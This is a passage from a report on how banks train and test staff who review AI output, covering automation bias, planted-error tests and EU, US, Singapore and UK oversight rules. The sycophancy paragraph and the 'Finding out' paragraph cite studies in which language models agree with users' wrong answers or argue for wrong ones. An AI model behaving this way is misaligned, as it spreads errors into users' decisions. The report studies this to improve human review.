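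All the doctors in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show that the course was useless. Doctors who hadn't taken it might have done even worse. But a bank that gives its staff 20 hours of similar instruction should expect wrong AI outputs to still mislead many of them.

Studies of students give mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI literacy lessons improved how students used a language model in a science task. It cites a 2025 preprint whose title states a contrary finding, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*.

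Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that users' mistakes spread into the AI's answers, which made both its advice and the users' final results worse. Teaching people about AI and prompting made the AI less likely to repeat their wrong answers directly, but it didn't stop the errors from spreading. A credit analyst could reduce the risk by asking the AI for a company's total debt without first saying that she thinks it is €8.2 million.

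### Practising with software that fails

A bank can also let staff experience failures during training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this on engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and recommended a repair. The students could also check the system's readings themselves.

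The students spent four hours learning to find faults by hand. On another day they trained with the aid for an hour, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail. During that hour, the aid missed two of ten faults for about half the students. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes.

The first time the aid missed a fault in this test, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked the fault too, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced failures in training. At the second missed fault, the rates were nearly equal, at 22.2% and 18.2%. The first group had apparently learned from a single failure during the test what the others had learned in training. In a bank, though, that first failure could let through a payment to someone on a sanctions list.

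The experiment had usable data from only 23 participants, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Participants were also tested on the same day as the training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last for months.

The training didn't reduce another kind of mistake. At the end of the test, the aid recommended the wrong repair, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had instead exposed people to wrong recommendations during training. They later checked recommendations more thoroughly, but didn't watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing.

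If bank staff behave the same way, an analyst who practises on false money-laundering alerts will get better at checking alerts but will still trust an empty queue. The staff who monitor how many payments and alerts arrive therefore need practice cases in which some are missing.

One in five of the students who followed the wrong recommendation had looked at all the readings that together showed it was wrong. Similarly, a log that shows a loan officer opened the payslip doesn't prove she compared it with the income in the system.

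The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The spacecraft experiment is consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". In that experiment, practice with failures sharply reduced one kind of error, at least for the first failure, but left the other as common as before.

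### Finding out that the AI was wrong

People can't learn from an AI system's errors unless they find out about them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of these with a language model before answering again. The researchers told some models always to argue for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

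When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, models that had been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for models that had been wrong. When participants didn't see the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds of model were equally persuasive. People mostly trusted the AI at first and lost that trust only when they saw evidence against it.

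A loan officer can get feedback about data faults much sooner than about repayment. If a colleague obtains payslips for a sample of her files, she can learn the next day which recorded incomes were wrong. The bank can give her feedback on her judgement of risk by using old loans whose outcomes it knows.

Participants in these experiments, many of them students, worked with models that were wrong every time, which makes the pattern easy to see. If bank software is wrong in 3% of cases, an officer who reviews five files has an 86% chance of seeing no errors. Practice cases therefore have to contain far more errors than real work does, and the trainer should tell staff the real rate, or they may reject too much of the software's output when they return to work.

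### Deciding before seeing the score

A 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, cited in *Verification Learning Theory*, found that people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to make their own judgment first. The apartment and loan experiments described earlier gave similar results. Judging first is a way of working more than a form of training, so a bank would have to build it into the screen reviewers use.

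People who make their own judgement before seeing an AI's advice can still be misled by it. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five public studies with 1,074 participants. In the art and dermatology studies, people answered, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer, and misleading advice made their performance worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that such advice similarly swayed pathology experts who had judged first, and more strongly under time pressure.

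The extra step could also take an hour out of an eight-hour day if it adds a minute to each of 60 files. A short forced pause is quicker. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants who rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation. The pause reduced inappropriate reliance and made final decisions more accurate. Even on all 60 files, it would take only ten minutes a day. But the pause may affect only the file a reviewer is working on, so a bank shouldn't assume that she will be more careful once it switches the pause off.

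### Do these results apply to bankers?

Students in an experiment have little to lose from a wrong answer, so they may check less carefully than employees would. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. In all four, experts did a task from their own job, and the evidence of bias was much weaker across studies of this kind.

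But experts can also do badly, even at familiar work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The system was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't carry over to hospitals or banks.

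*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports the experiment with loan evaluators that Lu described in the interview cited earlier. People and algorithm together outperformed either alone, whether the evaluators had limited or rich information. Evaluators who approached a case differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more often, but those disagreements didn't improve decisions. Contradictions in the algorithm's reasons were a better guide. Loan officers could practise finding such contradictions in old files, but the experiment didn't test any training.

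An experiment by Jung, of the University of Illinois, suggests that making loan officers aware of their bias may do little on its own. The officers were too generous to male applicants. Showing them their results on an unconscious bias test appeared to have no effect, but performance pay led them to screen applications more thoroughly and eliminated the bias. Officers using generative AI were more likely to follow its suggestions to approve poor loans if the applicant had a male name.

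The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. A bank that trains its loan officers well but still requires a long form to override the AI may therefore see little benefit from the training.

More evidence from inside a bank may come soon from *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025), a registered trial that gives a random group of loan officers access to an AI assistant from September 2025 through September 2026. The trial will examine, among other things, when officers follow the AI's advice and when they ignore it. It tests access to the assistant, so it won't show what training adds.

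### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A planted error is a fault that testers put into a file to see whether a reviewer finds it. The safest way to run the test is with copies of old files whose data someone has verified, in a practice version of the software that can't grant a loan or send a payment. If testers use the live queue, they have to intercept every file with a planted error before a decision takes effect.

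The reviewer must also have a way to find the error. If testers change an applicant's income from €2,500 to €5,200 in every document, nobody can discover it. They should leave an unaltered payslip that the reviewer has to request, or have a colleague play the employer on the phone and give the correct figure. In a few files, no available evidence should settle the question, so that the right answer is to escalate.

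If an officer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, her rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so she may normally miss anywhere from one in seven such errors to half of them. If she found 140 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%. A bank shouldn't rank two officers by their results on 20 errors each. It can estimate the team's rate by giving ten errors to each of 20 officers, though the interval will be somewhat wider than for 200 independent results because some officers are consistently better than others.

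Larger tests take a lot of time. If one file in 20 contains a planted error, a test with 200 errors needs 4,000 files, which take about 533 hours to review at eight minutes each. Planting an error in every fifth file cuts this to about 133 hours, but staff will soon expect errors and look harder than they normally do.

Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Suppose 15 of the 20 are obvious, such as an income of €52,000 a month for a shop assistant, and five are hidden, such as missing values that the software filled in. The officer finds 14 errors, 13 obvious and one hidden. If real errors at her bank are five obvious to every 15 hidden, she would find only about seven in 20. Testers should therefore copy errors from the bank's register of data faults. The register contains only faults that somebody noticed, so testers should also include errors found by checking the bank's data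 against outside sources.

A test that counts only the errors found rewards people for rejecting everything. The next table compares two invented officers who each review 20 files with planted errors and 80 correct ones. The last row applies their rates to 1,000 real outputs, 80 of them wrong.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 4 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
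| Wrong decisions per 1,000 real outputs | 70 | 284 |

Officer B finds more errors than Officer A, but the bank would make far fewer wrong decisions using the software alone than with Officer B reviewing its output. Officer A improves on the software slightly.

In experiments, people often reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Automation bias appeared in 3.9% of the cadets' results and 9.0% of the public's, but the cadets were no more willing to follow correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Liu found a similar trade-off in the art study, where people who were better at resisting misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right.

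A bank should also record the officer's answer before she sees the AI output, as Liu proposes. If she is right about 16 of 20 planted errors beforehand and 12 afterwards, the output has led her to abandon four correct answers. A colleague who gets 12 right both times has the same final score, but he needs to learn more about lending, and practice in resisting the AI output wouldn't help him much.

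The same tests work for generative AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), researchers put errors into some AI-written plans and drafts, then counted how many errors people missed and how often they questioned correct text. People's feedback was generally less accurate on the tasks with errors.

The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information to test whether their review is meaningful. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not necessarily when. If managers use the results to punish individuals, officers will protect themselves by sending every doubtful file to someone else.

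### Attendance and results

If a bank reports that 98% of its staff completed an AI course, it has measured attendance, not whether the training worked. Asking staff afterwards how confident they feel isn't a much better test. In one of the studies Liu reanalysed, a tutorial on logical reasoning made people better at judging their own performance, but they did no better when the AI was wrong.

Good scores during the course can also be misleading. *Verification Learning Theory* draws on older research showing that performance in practice poorly predicts what people retain, and that easy practice can teach less than hard practice. A test on new files weeks or months later is therefore a better measure of whether the training worked.

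A bank with several hundred loan officers could train a randomly chosen half in January, test everyone in April, and then train the rest. The difference between the two groups' results would show what the training achieved after three months. If the test used planted errors, the bank could also tell whether trained officers caught more faults or just rejected more files.

Training can fail in ways that attendance figures don't show. The special issue's editors describe a field experiment by Krakowski and colleagues in the sales force of a multinational pharmaceutical company. The researchers adapted procedures, authority, training and incentives to the way different salespeople think. Salespeople did better with AI when these were adapted to them, but AI without the adaptation could leave them worse off than before. Because all four changed together, the experiment can't show how much the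 training contributed.

### Who will know enough to check?

Credit analysts have traditionally learned their job by writing credit papers and having a senior colleague correct them. A partner at the consultancy KPMG in India argues in Business Today that if AI writes the first draft, junior analysts get less of that practice, and in ten years the bank may have few people who can tell that a draft is wrong. He adds that a team used to 50 decisions a day may soon face 500. For ten people working eight hours, that would cut the time for each decision from 96 minutes to under ten.

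The radiologists give the argument some support, since the most experienced resisted wrong suggestions best, though they also made many mistakes. Older laboratory work also supports it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people who had used the most highly automated aid had trouble when they had to go back to working by hand. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that AI improves joint results in the short term while weakening what people can do alone. It also cites experiments in which people kept reproducing an AI system's biases after they had stopped using it. None of this work measures whether, or how fast, credit analysts lose their skills.

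Some lost skills don't matter, such as adding up a balance sheet by hand. But an analyst has to understand what a shareholder loan is to see that €3,800 is an odd amount for one, and somebody has to be able to assess a company when the bank pauses its AI system.

The KPMG partner recommends rebuilding the apprenticeship by rotating staff into hands-on work, letting them review cases alongside the AI, and giving them libraries of cases with planted errors. He offers no data, and his firm advises companies on AI, but the proposal is easy to test. If each junior analyst writes one credit paper in ten without AI, the bank saves less time than it hoped but gets a regular measure of what each analyst can do alone.

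How a junior analyst practises probably matters as much as how often. *Verification Learning Theory* describes three experiments in which people judged the nutrients in meals. They learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation, and from a correct explanation shown after they had given their own answer. An analyst could therefore draft her view of the company first, then see the AI's version and a senior colleague's corrections.

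AI can also help people improve. In two case studies on hacker and drug-trafficking forums, Te'eni and colleagues had people and software give each other feedback on how they classified messages, and both got better over eight rounds. A bank could do something similar by having analysts and the AI system separately assess the same companies from past cases, then discuss where they differ and check the signed accounts to see which was right.

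## What do laws and supervisors require?

Training reviewers and testing them with planted errors costs money, so how much a bank does will depend partly on what the law requires. In the EU, lenders that score consumers with AI will soon have to train the employees who oversee it. In the US, the main guidance on banks' models isn't enforceable.

A bank that breaks a binding law risks a fine or an order to stop. Supervisory expectations have less force, but a supervisor can ask about them and press a bank that ignores them. Voluntary practices, such as those in an industry handbook, are only advice.

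The EU's AI Act is binding law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text. In Singapore, MAS issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that set out supervisory expectations, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. The US guidance dates from 17 April 2026, and its column in the table is based on the summary in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

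| | EU AI Act (credit scoring of individuals) | Singapore guidelines (all AI) | US guidance (statistical models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding law | Supervisory expectation | Not enforceable |
| Reliable data | Training data representative and as free of errors as possible; case data relevant and representative | Data governance throughout a system's life | Model testing and validation |
| Traceability | Automatic logs; attention to the origin of training data | An inventory of AI systems, their training data and the people accountable | Not a listed topic |
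| Understandable output | Instructions for the bank, an explanation for the applicant | An assessment of explainability before using a vendor's AI | Not a listed topic |
| Clear authority | Reviewers can override the output and stop the system | Clear accountability at the top and human control of systems | Clear policies, roles and responsibilities |
| Training | Reviewers need competence and training | Skilled staff | Not a listed topic |
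| Start | Mostly 2 December 2027 | October 2027 and October 2028 | April 2026 |

### Which employees the EU's strictest rules reach

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which it lists by use. One entry covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies) or establish their credit score, but excludes those used to detect financial fraud.

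Of the loan officer, the money-laundering analyst and the credit analyst, only the loan officer clearly works with a high-risk system. A money-laundering alert doesn't assess whether anyone can repay a loan. Another entry on the high-risk list covers some AI for investigating crime, but only when law enforcement authorities, EU bodies or someone acting on their behalf uses it, so it presumably doesn't cover a bank that monitors its own payments. The credit analyst's draft paper is about a company, so it falls outside the list too, unless the borrower is a sole trader or the system also scores a director who guarantees the loan.

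The list leaves out corporate lending because it is meant to protect people's access to essential services. The Act's detailed duties on data, logs and oversight therefore won't apply to a draft that understates a company's debt by almost €4 million, even though that error can cost a bank far more than one consumer loan.

AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance are also listed as high-risk, which a bank might not expect. A bank that uses one to rank its loan officers by their overrides would therefore have two high-risk systems to manage.

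The Act covers the loan officer's software only if it counts as AI. Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs. The traffic light at the German lenders followed if-then rules that managers had written, so it may not qualify. If it doesn't, the Act would not help the couple with the severance agreement, even though a data fault would have kept them from getting the loan. The European Commission has been preparing guidance on which systems are high-risk, but it was still a draft in mid-August, according to Kowalski (2026), a partner at a law firm.

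### Provider or deployer?

The AI Act divides responsibility between two main parties. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. If a bank buys a scoring system from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own system is both and has to meet both sets of duties.

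A bank can also become a provider without building anything if it puts its own name on a vendor's high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose. For example, a bank that sets up a general-purpose assistant to judge whether consumers can repay their loans takes on the duties of a provider. It would then be responsible for the quality of any training data used to develop the system, which it has probably never seen.

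The Omnibus gives a bank in this position some help by requiring the original provider to hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. A provider that breaks this duty can be fined. But the duty doesn't apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider can do that with one sentence in its terms, so a bank should check for it before letting staff use a general assistant on loan applications.

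The roles are less clear when a bank buys scores from a credit bureau. A bureau that calculates scores with its own AI system is that system's provider and probably also its deployer. The bank receives only a number, so it is doubtful whether the bank uses the system "under its authority". If it doesn't, it has no deployer's duties for the bureau's system, but it would still have them for any AI system of its own that takes the score as an input.

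### Stricter rules for training data than for case data

Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Developers must also consider where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, which gaps remain, and what each item is supposed to measure. For example, a developer who asks what an income of zero is supposed to measure may discover that some zeros belong to people living on severance pay.

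Developers also have to check for bias, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs. Earnest, a US student lender, allegedly had such a problem when it modelled new decisions on its underwriters' old ones. In the EU, a provider of a similar system would have to examine the old decisions for bias before training on them.

The Act demands much less of case data. Under Article 26, a bank that controls the input data must ensure that the data is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The article doesn't explicitly require the data to be accurate or complete. If an employee types €5,200 instead of €2,500, the income is still relevant to the loan, and one typing mistake among thousands of files doesn't make the bank's data unrepresentative. The Act therefore does little to prevent such errors, which are the hardest for a loan officer to spot.

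Other rules cover part of this gap. The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, including the principle that personal data must be accurate. BCBS 239 and the ECB's guide also call for accurate data, though mainly in reports on a bank's risks.

The Omnibus makes it easier to check for bias. A bank can't test whether a model is unfair to an ethnic minority if it doesn't know which applicants belong to that minority, and EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. Until July, the AI Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using sensitive data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends that legal basis to deployers.

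To use sensitive data to find and correct bias, a bank must show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. It must also limit access to authorised staff and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It can't pass the records to anyone else, so a bank that finds bias in a vendor's model could report the finding but not send the vendor the sensitive data behind it. Deployers are allowed but not required to use data this way, so a bank that doesn't want to know about bias can choose not to test for it.

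### Logs that may not reach the payslip

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act says the log must include the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

For credit scoring, the Act specifies only the log's purposes, which are to help people spot risks and major changes and to monitor how the system works. A log with the time, the model version and the score might be enough to comply. A bank could use it to find every decision made with a faulty version, but not to trace an applicant's income back to her payslip.

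Deployers have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Banks keep them with the records that financial services law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer. When Equifax publicly acknowledged that it had issued wrong scores, a lender that kept its logs for only six months would have had about six weeks left before the first affected logs expired. If a borrower defaulted two years after the original decision and then disputed it, that lender would no longer have the logs.

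The provider also has to write technical documentation that covers the origin and main characteristics of the training data, so that authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems can assess compliance. Unless the bank has become the provider, it can count only on the instructions for use, which describe the training data "when appropriate".

### What a reviewer must be able to do

Article 13 requires those instructions to state how accurate the system is, how the provider measured this, what could make it less accurate, and how to interpret its output. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups and the input data it needs.

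These are mostly facts about the system as a whole. The Act doesn't expressly require a score of 555 to come with a note that the applicant's income was missing. A bank could argue that the note is still necessary, because Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, and they can't do that without knowing that the software made up the income. That reading seems sensible, but a bank that wants the note should put it in its contract with the vendor.

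Article 14 goes further. Providers have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the employee must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- disregard, override or reverse an output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

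Naming automation bias in a law is unusual, but making people aware of the bias is a weak remedy. In the spacecraft experiment, most students who had only heard a warning still overlooked the first fault the aid missed.

Under Article 26 of the Act, the bank has to assign human oversight to employees with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The Act sets no maximum caseload and leaves banks free to organise the work. "Support" could be read to include enough time, since a loan officer who has no time to fill in the override form has formal authority but little support.

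A bank must also suspend its use of a system if it has reason to believe that the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must then inform the provider or distributor and the responsible authority without undue delay. The employee who can pause a system therefore needs direct contact with the people who notify the authorities.

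A bank that complies with existing financial rules on internal governance counts as having met the AI Act's ongoing monitoring duty. This avoids two sets of paperwork, but it makes the duty only as demanding as those rules.

### A weaker duty to teach staff about AI

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, applies to every organisation that provides or uses AI at work, including for money-laundering alerts and draft credit papers. It originally required them to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they only have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

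The EU's lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller ones. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* concludes that businesses now face less risk if an individual employee knows too little, and advises them to keep records of what they have done.

The softening of the AI Act's literacy duty affects the credit analyst and the money-laundering analyst more than the loan officer. Article 26 will separately require training for people who oversee high-risk systems, which covers the loan officer, but the literacy duty is the Act's only training provision for the two analysts.

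A purely generic course could still fall short, because the measures have to take account of employees' experience and of how and on whom the organisation uses the AI. A bank that teaches its money-laundering analysts how to write prompts, but nothing about missing currencies, would struggle to show that it had considered the context if anyone checked.

### What a refused applicant can demand

Banks will have to tell applicants that they use a high-risk AI system in decisions about them. Before a bank first uses such a system for credit scoring, it must also assess how the system could affect fundamental rights. The assessment describes who is likely to be affected, what harm they could face, how human oversight works, and how the bank will handle complaints. The bank must report the results to the authority.

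A bank could use the assessment to discover that a form has no field for severance pay, provided somebody asks whose circumstances the form might not cover. But because the assessment is only a description, a bank can complete it accurately even if its review process catches few errors.

If the bank refuses the loan, Article 86 lets the applicant ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the refusal has legal or similarly significant effects and the applicant considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

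Whether an explanation under Article 86 helps someone find a data fault depends on what the bank includes. For the applicant whose missing income the software replaced with the average, the bank could explain that his high credit use took 45 points off his score. That is accurate and arguably one of the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't tell him that the bank used the wrong income. He would see the error at once if the explanation listed the values the system used for him. Article 86 doesn't expressly require that list, but a bank that wants to catch its own errors has good reason to provide it.

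Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract, but in that case the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

At the German lenders, a refusal may still count as "solely" automated if the front-desk employee has no real power to change a red light, because her presence then does little to make it a human decision. A bank that wants to rely on her review should be able to show that she sometimes changes the result and has the information to know when she should.

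The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in the same reform package as the Omnibus. According to White & Case, the changes were still under negotiation in summer 2026, so banks can't yet base their plans on them.

### When the EU rules start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards that providers need and the national bodies meant to assess compliance were both late. Systems on the list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027. A later date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI covered by product safety laws, such as AI in lifts or medical devices, and doesn't concern lending.

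The Act applies to a credit-scoring system that a bank puts into service before the 2027 date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A system launched in November 2027 and never redesigned could stay outside the rules indefinitely. It isn't obvious whether retraining the same model on newer loans counts as a significant design change.

The exception gives banks a reason not to update old models, which could make the data problem worse. A bank that delays an update to avoid new duties may score today's applicants using outdated data, and the tests of CredWise showed how much default rates can change in a year.

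The start date for Article 86 is less certain. A pre-Omnibus copy of the EU AI Act's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026. The Omnibus didn't postpone the section containing Article 86, which suggests that applicants already have the right to an explanation. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so a bank could argue that it has none until December 2027. Customers will want to know the reasons for a decision either way, so a lender would be wise to prepare its explanations now.

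### The US: guidance without enforcement

In April 2026, three US agencies, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, jointly issued guidance on managing model risk, the risk of loss or harm from faulty or misused models. It replaces guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that practices appropriately vary with a bank's risks and how it uses models.

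The guidance covers how banks develop, test, use, validate and monitor models, who is responsible, and how to validate a vendor's products. Validation includes checking whether a model's underlying idea is sound and comparing its results with what happened. Comparing a credit model's predicted defaults with real ones can expose poor calibration, but it won't reveal a wrong income in one borrower's file.

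The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC writes that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too.

Its definition of a model is also narrow. It includes complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, but excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. This distinction can be awkward to apply, as JPMorgan's faulty value-at-risk figure shows. The value-at-risk model would surely qualify, but the error was a wrong division in a spreadsheet, which a bank would miss if it validated only the theory.

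The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing, so it doesn't help a US credit analyst who reviews an AI-written credit paper. In April the agencies said they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including both technologies. A request for information collects views and creates no duties.

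The agencies also withdrew a 1997 document on credit-scoring models and a 2021 document on models in systems for catching money laundering. The general guidance can still cover the loan officer's score and the analyst's alert if statistical models produce them.

US banks still can't ignore bad data. JPMorgan, Equifax and Earnest all had to pay after the failures described earlier. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons, and a lender can't give the true reasons if its staff don't know them.

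US authorities have thus acted after something went wrong, using laws that have little to do with AI. This approach has an advantage over the EU's because it doesn't depend on whether software counts as AI. But a fine comes too late to fix earlier failures, such as the orders that went unmonitored in the years before JPMorgan found its data gaps.

### Singapore: one standard for every kind of AI

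Singapore's guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that this includes generative AI and AI agents. Singapore's guidelines therefore cover all three employees (the loan officer, the money-laundering analyst and the credit analyst), unlike the EU's high-risk rules or the US guidance.

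How much a bank has to do depends on the risk. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that basic policies, such as a ban on entering client information, are enough for tasks where poor AI performance is unlikely to do material harm, like proofreading emails or summarising internal meeting notes. Credit decisions need more robust controls, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) wants banks to pay particular attention to AI that could unfairly deny someone a loan.

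A wrong debt figure in a draft credit paper can change a large lending decision. A bank should therefore classify the drafting of credit papers by the decision it supports, even though the task looks like office work such as summarising a meeting.

Banks have to keep an inventory of their AI systems that records each one's approved uses, its training data and the people accountable for it. If a vendor discloses a fault in its training data, a bank with a good inventory can look up which systems are affected and whom to call. The inventory doesn't cover individual figures, so a credit analyst would still need a lineage record to trace one from the draft paper back to note 14.

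MAS also holds banks accountable for AI that someone else built or operates, even if the vendor promises that its data are good. Before using a vendor's tool, a bank should assess how transparent and explainable it is and plan for unexpected behaviour. If the bank can't reduce the risk to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the tool. MAS is stricter than the AI Act in one respect, since the Act splits duties between provider and deployer and leaves a bank to work out which are its own.

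The guidelines take effect in two phases. From 7 October 2027, banks need governance, an inventory of their AI systems and a way to assess risks. By 7 October 2028, they should also meet the expectations on testing, monitoring, human control and skilled staff. The expectations most important to a reviewer therefore come last, two years after publication. This order is logical, because a bank has to know which AI systems it has before it can train people to review them.

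MAS's consultation draft of November 2025 gives more detail on data and oversight. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, it called for data that are representative, high-quality and fit for purpose throughout a system's life. It said that how explainable a system must be depends partly on how much the final decision relies on AI. It also said that banks should regularly review their controls on human oversight. To do this seriously, a bank would have to ask whether its reviewers catch errors, although the summary of the draft mentions no particular test.

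Banks can get more practical help from voluntary material. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes a handbook on generative AI from the banks' association and a toolkit with case studies from financial institutions, which MAS released in March 2026. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on AI agents would be useful. Its SAFR framework is not a supervisory expectation, so banks that already use agents have few detailed rules to follow.

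### The UK and the global proposals

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, has a statement on model risk (SS1/23). The FCA has published examples of good and bad practice, and the ICO has guidance on human review under data protection law.

The ICO comes closest to asking for proof that oversight is effective. Its "mystery shopping" test is much more specific than the AI Act's requirement for effective oversight, but the ICO only suggests it.

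The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from major economies, has proposed 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI. The practices are for boards and senior managers, and cover how an institution governs AI as a whole and the stages of building and using it. The FSB calls them a menu, which suggests that institutions can choose what fits. It took comments until 22 July 2026 and asked, among other things, whether the practices give the right weight to AI in general and to newer forms such as agents.

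A menu of practices isn't binding, but common practices could spare a large bank with many supervisors from building a different review process in each country. They would be more useful to reviewers if they also described how to measure whether a review works.

### A duty to review, but no test of the review

The two invented banks described earlier had the same override rate, but the second was left with far more wrong decisions. If they operated in the EU after 2027, both could assign oversight to trained employees with the authority to override, have a stop button, and keep their logs. An inspector who checked them line by line against Article 14 and the staffing rules in Article 26 could find no difference between them.

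The inspector might have a stronger argument if he relied on the word "effectively" in Article 14. If the article requires a system that people can oversee effectively, he could ask the second bank for evidence that its reviewers catch errors. But the article does not define how to measure effectiveness, set a minimum detection rate or require anyone to collect detection figures. It also mainly concerns the system's design, so the provider could reply that the system allowed good oversight and the bank's staff failed to provide it.

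There are good reasons not to write a detection rate into law. Banks would plant easy errors to meet it. A rate that suits consumer loans would not suit sanctions alerts, where a single miss can be serious. A bank that aimed only for a high rate could also end up with reviewers like Officer B, who rejected too many correct outputs.

A more modest duty would avoid most of these problems. Supervisors could require banks to measure, for each important use of AI, how many errors their reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they reject. The bank would choose and explain the test, and the supervisor would examine both the errors planted in it and the results. The delayed EU standards and MAS's review of oversight controls could both include something like this.

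In the 2026 UK survey, far more firms reported having AI policies than monitoring or reviewing their systems. Banks will probably comply with rules that require a policy and a named reviewer. But a loan officer named as the reviewer still needs the applicant's payslip, and hardly any of the rules on AI itself would require her bank to get it for her.

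## How do the four requirements work together in a loan decision?

Suppose a bank goes beyond its legal duties and meets all four requirements: reliable data, understandable output, clear authority and training. A hypothetical loan to a small joinery shows what each requirement contributes and what goes wrong without it.

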